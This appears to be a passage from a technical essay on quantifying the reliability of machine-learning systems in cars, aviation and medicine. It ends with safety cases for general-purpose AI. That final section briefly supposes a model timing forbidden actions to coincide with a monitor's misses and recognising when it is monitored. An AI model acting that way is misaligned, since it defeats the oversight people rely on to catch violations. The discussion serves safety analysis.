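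Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm give the example of software that checks whether a car is on a road where the driver may let go of the wheel. They suggest a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres for the vehicle, and allow the software one false classification in ten hours. At 100 km/h, a car covers 1,000 kilometres in ten hours, so the two figures are consistent only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications leads to an undesired event. The figures are illustrative, and they do not derive this ratio, which someone would have to measure in a real project.

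Werling and colleagues think the main gap in the standards is how to break a vehicle's risk target down into targets for its components. For cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road, ISO 21448 suggests doing this but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, assumes this has already been done. BMW's engineers fill this gap by simulating many random versions of each hazardous scenario, using measured error rates for the components.

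ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 both treat explanations as evidence about the design. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024; "XAI" means explainable AI), ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a network bases its decisions on relevant data or on artefacts. A manufacturer can make this analysis a pass/fail test. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for identifying the causes of AI errors, which is why NVIDIA's rubric favoured causal methods. Neither use produces an estimate of events per kilometre.

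### Aviation

Aircraft engineers calculate failure probabilities for hardware but normally not for software. For software, they follow a strict development process and then treat the remaining programming errors as sufficiently unlikely. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in the second issue of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024) that this is not enough for a trained network, because its errors are partly statistical. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA wants the network's performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of how often each type of failure will occur. EASA concedes in a footnote that linking probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more research.

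EASA suggests starting with the error rate on the development data and adding a margin for the generalisation gap, the difference between this rate and the rate on new inputs. For a finished network and n independent test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(3.0/(2n)) at 95% confidence, or 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 inputs. That is 40 times the bound from the rule of three, which applies when the network passes every test. EASA also warns that these error rates are averages, so its procedure includes a search for regions of the input space where the network does badly. An explanation of failures could help to find these regions.

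The *Concept Paper* distinguishes two audiences for explanations. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need details of how the model works so they can find errors and their causes. Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations they can understand in time to act on.

Explanations affect the estimated failure probability only indirectly, by testing an assumption behind it. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, derives failure probabilities from statistics on test data. These are valid only if the data match the conditions of use, and explanations can reveal that they don't. In one demonstration, an aircraft detector mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor rests on a cone-like part. The report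 recommends first assuming that the network uses its data in a way that doesn't match the conditions of use, then gathering enough evidence from explanations to reject this assumption. It also warns that applying explanation methods blindly can create false confidence.

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March and that EASA still had not responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its *Concept Paper*, which adds systems that operate with a remote human or none.

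In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that it initially limits how critical an AI system's function can be and that it doesn't allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. For airborne equipment, the second *Concept Paper* excludes networks from the two highest assurance levels, which engineers generally assign to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

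### A medical device

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and indicates whether to refer the patient to a specialist, without needing a doctor to interpret the image. In a trial of 900 patients, the system detected the disease in about 87% of those who had it and correctly cleared about 90% of those who did not. Only about 200 patients had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 82% to 91%.

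The system has separate detectors for signs that doctors recognise, such as small haemorrhages. This built-in explanation may reassure a reviewer that the system looks for the right things, but the error rates came from the trial. A system that misses 13% of cases can still be worthwhile because many people with diabetes don't have their eyes checked regularly.

A trial's error rates may not hold in another clinic. To show how image conditions affect performance, Cima and colleagues cite a different retinal system, which Google tested in clinics in Thailand. It rejected about a fifth of the first photographs as too poor to grade, often because of bad lighting. Rejecting a photograph is safer than misreading it, but the patient still leaves without a result.

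### What certification experts said in 2024

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on AI and certification between January and March 2024. They concluded that explanations can help developers find biases and failures but would have only a limited effect on certification, because certification relies on comprehensive and correct information about a system. All the experts considered explainability important, yet most development processes they knew of did not include suitable methods, partly because clients did not see enough value in explanations to pay for them. Practitioners often chose SHAP because it was free and easy to use, even though they doubted its reliability.

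The interviewers recruited the experts from their own networks in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, so the study is better evidence of why experts are sceptical than of how many are.

Guidance has improved since then. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and ISO/PAS 8800 followed later that year. An ISO/IEC technical specification (2025) describes methods for meeting the explanation needs of different groups, such as developers and users. But *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) reports that concrete ways to check compliance with the Act were still limited at the end of 2025. The experts' main objection, that requiring an explanation doesn't make the available methods comprehensive or correct, also still applies.

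### Three billion hours

Aviation guidance sets a target of less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition. At a constant failure rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), so the rule of three also works for hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years of continuous flight. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years, and a single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. For "major" failures, which are less serious, the target is one in 100,000 hours. This takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 such aircraft could fly in a year. EASA's initial limit on criticality keeps networks roughly within this testable range, although EASA's stated reasons for the limit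 are limited experience and a lack of accepted methods.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993, in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, that no statistical method avoids these numbers. Programmers can fix each error they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but the extrapolation also takes an impractical amount of testing. Several teams can write separate versions of a program and combine the outputs by vote, but calculating the failure rate then requires assuming that the versions fail independently. Experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Measuring these joint failures directly is as hard as measuring the failure rate of the whole system. The same problem affects BMW's calculation for three sensors.

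In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems*. They showed that someone who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it only about a 50% chance of running another t hours without failure. Good engineering practice, proofs and experience with similar systems can add confidence, but to reach a claim of one in a billion, an assessor has to believe a claim almost as strong before testing starts.

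Both papers are about whether anyone can demonstrate such reliability before the software enters service. Neither denies that software can be this reliable, and conventional aircraft software has a very good record.

### Adding prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results. The standard method requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could justify one in full. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) argues that an assessor is more likely to be able to defend a partial statement, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the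 final claim.

Suppose the assessor has prior confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε and wants to claim that it is at most p, where p is larger than ε. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After T hours without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ) e^(−(p − ε)T))

The next table shows how many failure-free hours it takes to reach 95% confidence if ε is a tenth of p.

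| Prior confidence θ | Claim of one in 100,000 hours | Claim of one in a billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| None (rule of three) | 300,000 | 3.0 billion |
| 50% | 327,000 | 3.3 billion |
| 80% | 173,000 | 1.7 billion |
| 90% | 83,000 | 0.8 billion |

With 50% prior confidence, the Bayesian calculation requires slightly longer testing than the rule of three because "95% confidence" means something different in each. Under the rule of three, a system that fails more often than claimed would pass the test at most 5% of the time, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that the claim is true.

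For the weaker claim, a good prior reduces a year of fleet testing to a few months. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly notes that high prior confidence could make the testing of self-driving cars feasible. For a claim of one in a billion, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior. An assessor who is 90% confident in that claim before testing is 90.01% confident after a million failure-free hours.

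Networks do sometimes fail in testing, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to this case. If the prior allows a failure rate of zero, the least favourable prior can put all of θ there. A failure in testing rules out that rate, so the guaranteed confidence drops to zero. Assessors avoid this by also stating a lower limit, a failure rate they are sure the system can't go below.

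### Using an explanation as the prior

An explanation of a network's failures could supply the prior confidence. Suppose engineers have repaired the driver camera so that it copes with turned heads under high light and with mirrored sunglasses. They believe that these two conditions caused practically all the failures. If they are right, the failure probability is now at most one in ten million. They are 90% confident in this explanation, and if it is wrong, they know nothing about the failure probability. The repaired network then passes 10,000 new tests drawn from the operational profile. The calculation has four steps:

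1. Find the least favourable failure probability for the case where the explanation is wrong. It is about one in 10,000, because a much higher one would probably have shown up in the tests and a much lower one would do little harm.
2. Calculate how often a network this bad would pass all the tests: 0.9999^10,000, or 37%.
3. Update the doubt about the explanation. It falls from 10% to 0.037 / (0.037 + 0.9), or 3.9%.
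4. Combine the two cases: 0.039 × 0.0001 + 0.961 × 0.0000001 ≈ 0.000004.

The engineers can support a failure probability of about four in a million, 40 times what the explanation implies. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of doubt and for an explanation that implies a much lower failure probability.

| Initial doubt about the explanation | Failures per million inputs if it implies one in ten million | If it implies one in a billion |
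|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 28 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Making the explanation's claim 100 times stronger hardly changes the result unless the doubt is already very small. Reducing the doubt from 10% to 1% improves the result by a factor of eight or more.

Even the 90% is hard to justify. The explanation has to be complete, but most of the evidence for explanations concerns whether a stated cause is real. SEDE's rules, for example, mostly described real conditions but left out five of its 31 clusters. The best support would be a track record, but even if engineers had explained the failures of 20 similar networks and every list of causes had later proved complete, the rate of incomplete explanations could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need about 300 such networks.

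The evidence for the explanation also has to be separate from the tests. If engineers become confident in their list of causes because the repaired network passed 10,000 tests, they can't use those tests again to update that confidence.

### When an estimate stops applying

An estimate applies to one version of a network under one operational profile. If drivers start to meet a known condition more often, engineers can put the new exposure into the exposure-weighted sum. Measuring the new exposure takes little work because nobody has to check whether the network's outputs were right. With 10,000 images, engineers can estimate an exposure of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. If the failure rate inside the condition has changed, they need correct labels to measure the new rate, which takes more work.

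New kinds of input are harder to handle. EASA expects a monitor to detect inputs outside the conditions for which the network was designed, and the rest of the system to keep operation safe when this happens. Cima and colleagues suggest tracking the brightness, contrast and entropy (a measure of texture) of each image. Another option is to compress the images to a few numbers and compare their distribution with that of the development data. A mismatch shows that the images have changed, but a match is only weak evidence that they haven't, because compression may discard the detail that changed. Preprocessing can also hide a problem. If software brightens a very dark image to a normal level before the check, the image passes even though much of its detail is missing.

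Attackers choose inputs to make the network fail, so those inputs don't follow the operational profile. If a network fails on one ordinary input in a million, and one input in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, the overall failure probability is about 0.0005, or 500 times the rate on ordinary inputs. EASA's *Concept Paper* describes attackers who make small changes to inputs, tamper with training data, or send a model many queries to learn its weaknesses. It also reports that no known protection works in all cases and that a network's defences may become ineffective sooner than those of ordinary aircraft technology. Past attack rates are a poor guide to future ones because attackers share methods that work.

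ISO/PAS 8800 requires manufacturers to have any modified AI system, including a retrained network, approved again before they release it. Some evidence from before the retraining may still count. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that use safe operation before a change as evidence about the changed system, assuming the change was an improvement. Doubt about this assumption limits the final claim just as doubt about an explanation does.

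Monitoring a system in use can eventually provide more evidence than any test. A million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, accumulate three billion hours in seven and a half years. But people are exposed to the risk while the evidence is being collected. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation accumulates.

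With a strong prior, this can work well. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system has no fault that could cause a crash. If it has run for t hours without a crash, conservative Bayesian inference gives it at least a 97% chance of running another t hours without one, compared with 50% without prior knowledge. The company could therefore double the total hours at each stage and keep the risk of a crash in that stage below 3%. But that 90% is a bold assumption for a system built around a neural network. The method also counts a period as safe if its failures went unnoticed.

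### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written safety cases for decades. A driver camera's use is narrow enough that engineers can list the conditions it will operate in and estimate how common each one is, which gives its operational profile. A general-purpose language model might write code, answer medical questions or operate a web browser, and people keep finding new uses for it, so its developer can't specify its operational profile in advance.

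*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out several arguments that depend less on the profile. One is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. If experts try hard to get dangerous help from a model and fail, it matters less what ordinary users will ask. This argument weakens as models become more capable, and it depends on the experts trying as hard as a real attacker would.

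Another argument is that safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to do harm. Suppose a model attempts a forbidden action in one task in 10,000 and a monitor misses 1% of forbidden actions. If the attempts and misses are independent, one task in a million ends in an undetected violation. If the model makes its attempts mainly when the monitor is likely to miss them, the rate could be close to one in 10,000. Developers' internal analyses may show whether a model recognises that it is being monitored, but they don't yet measure how closely its attempts coincide with the monitor's misses.

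People disagree about whether such a safety case should state a failure probability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for the UK Ministry of Defence, accepts that quantitative methods don't suit all software, but argues that where they do, people who don't use them may miss opportunities to reduce risk. A number also makes it possible to compare versions of a model and, unlike a rating of "low", to estimate how many failures to expect from a given amount of use. For example, Anthropic's figure for certain violations in internal use, fewer than 0.01% of completions, means fewer than 100 detected cases per million.

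The main argument against giving a probability is that readers will forget its conditions. Anthropic's figure, for example, covers only violations that its monitoring can detect when its own staff use the model. Attacks may have no stable rate to estimate. For catastrophes that have never happened, the probability would come almost entirely from the prior, and its precision would be misleading. These objections are much stronger against a single overall probability of catastrophe than against the rate of a defined failure in a defined use, which a developer can measure and update.

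An estimate of catastrophic risk can still be useful if it accounts for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million per year. If reviewers see a 1% chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and the risk in that case would be 1% per year, the total is about one in 10,000 per year. Both of the reviewers' figures are guesses, but stating them lets others challenge them and shows that more work on the one-in-a-million estimate would barely change the total.
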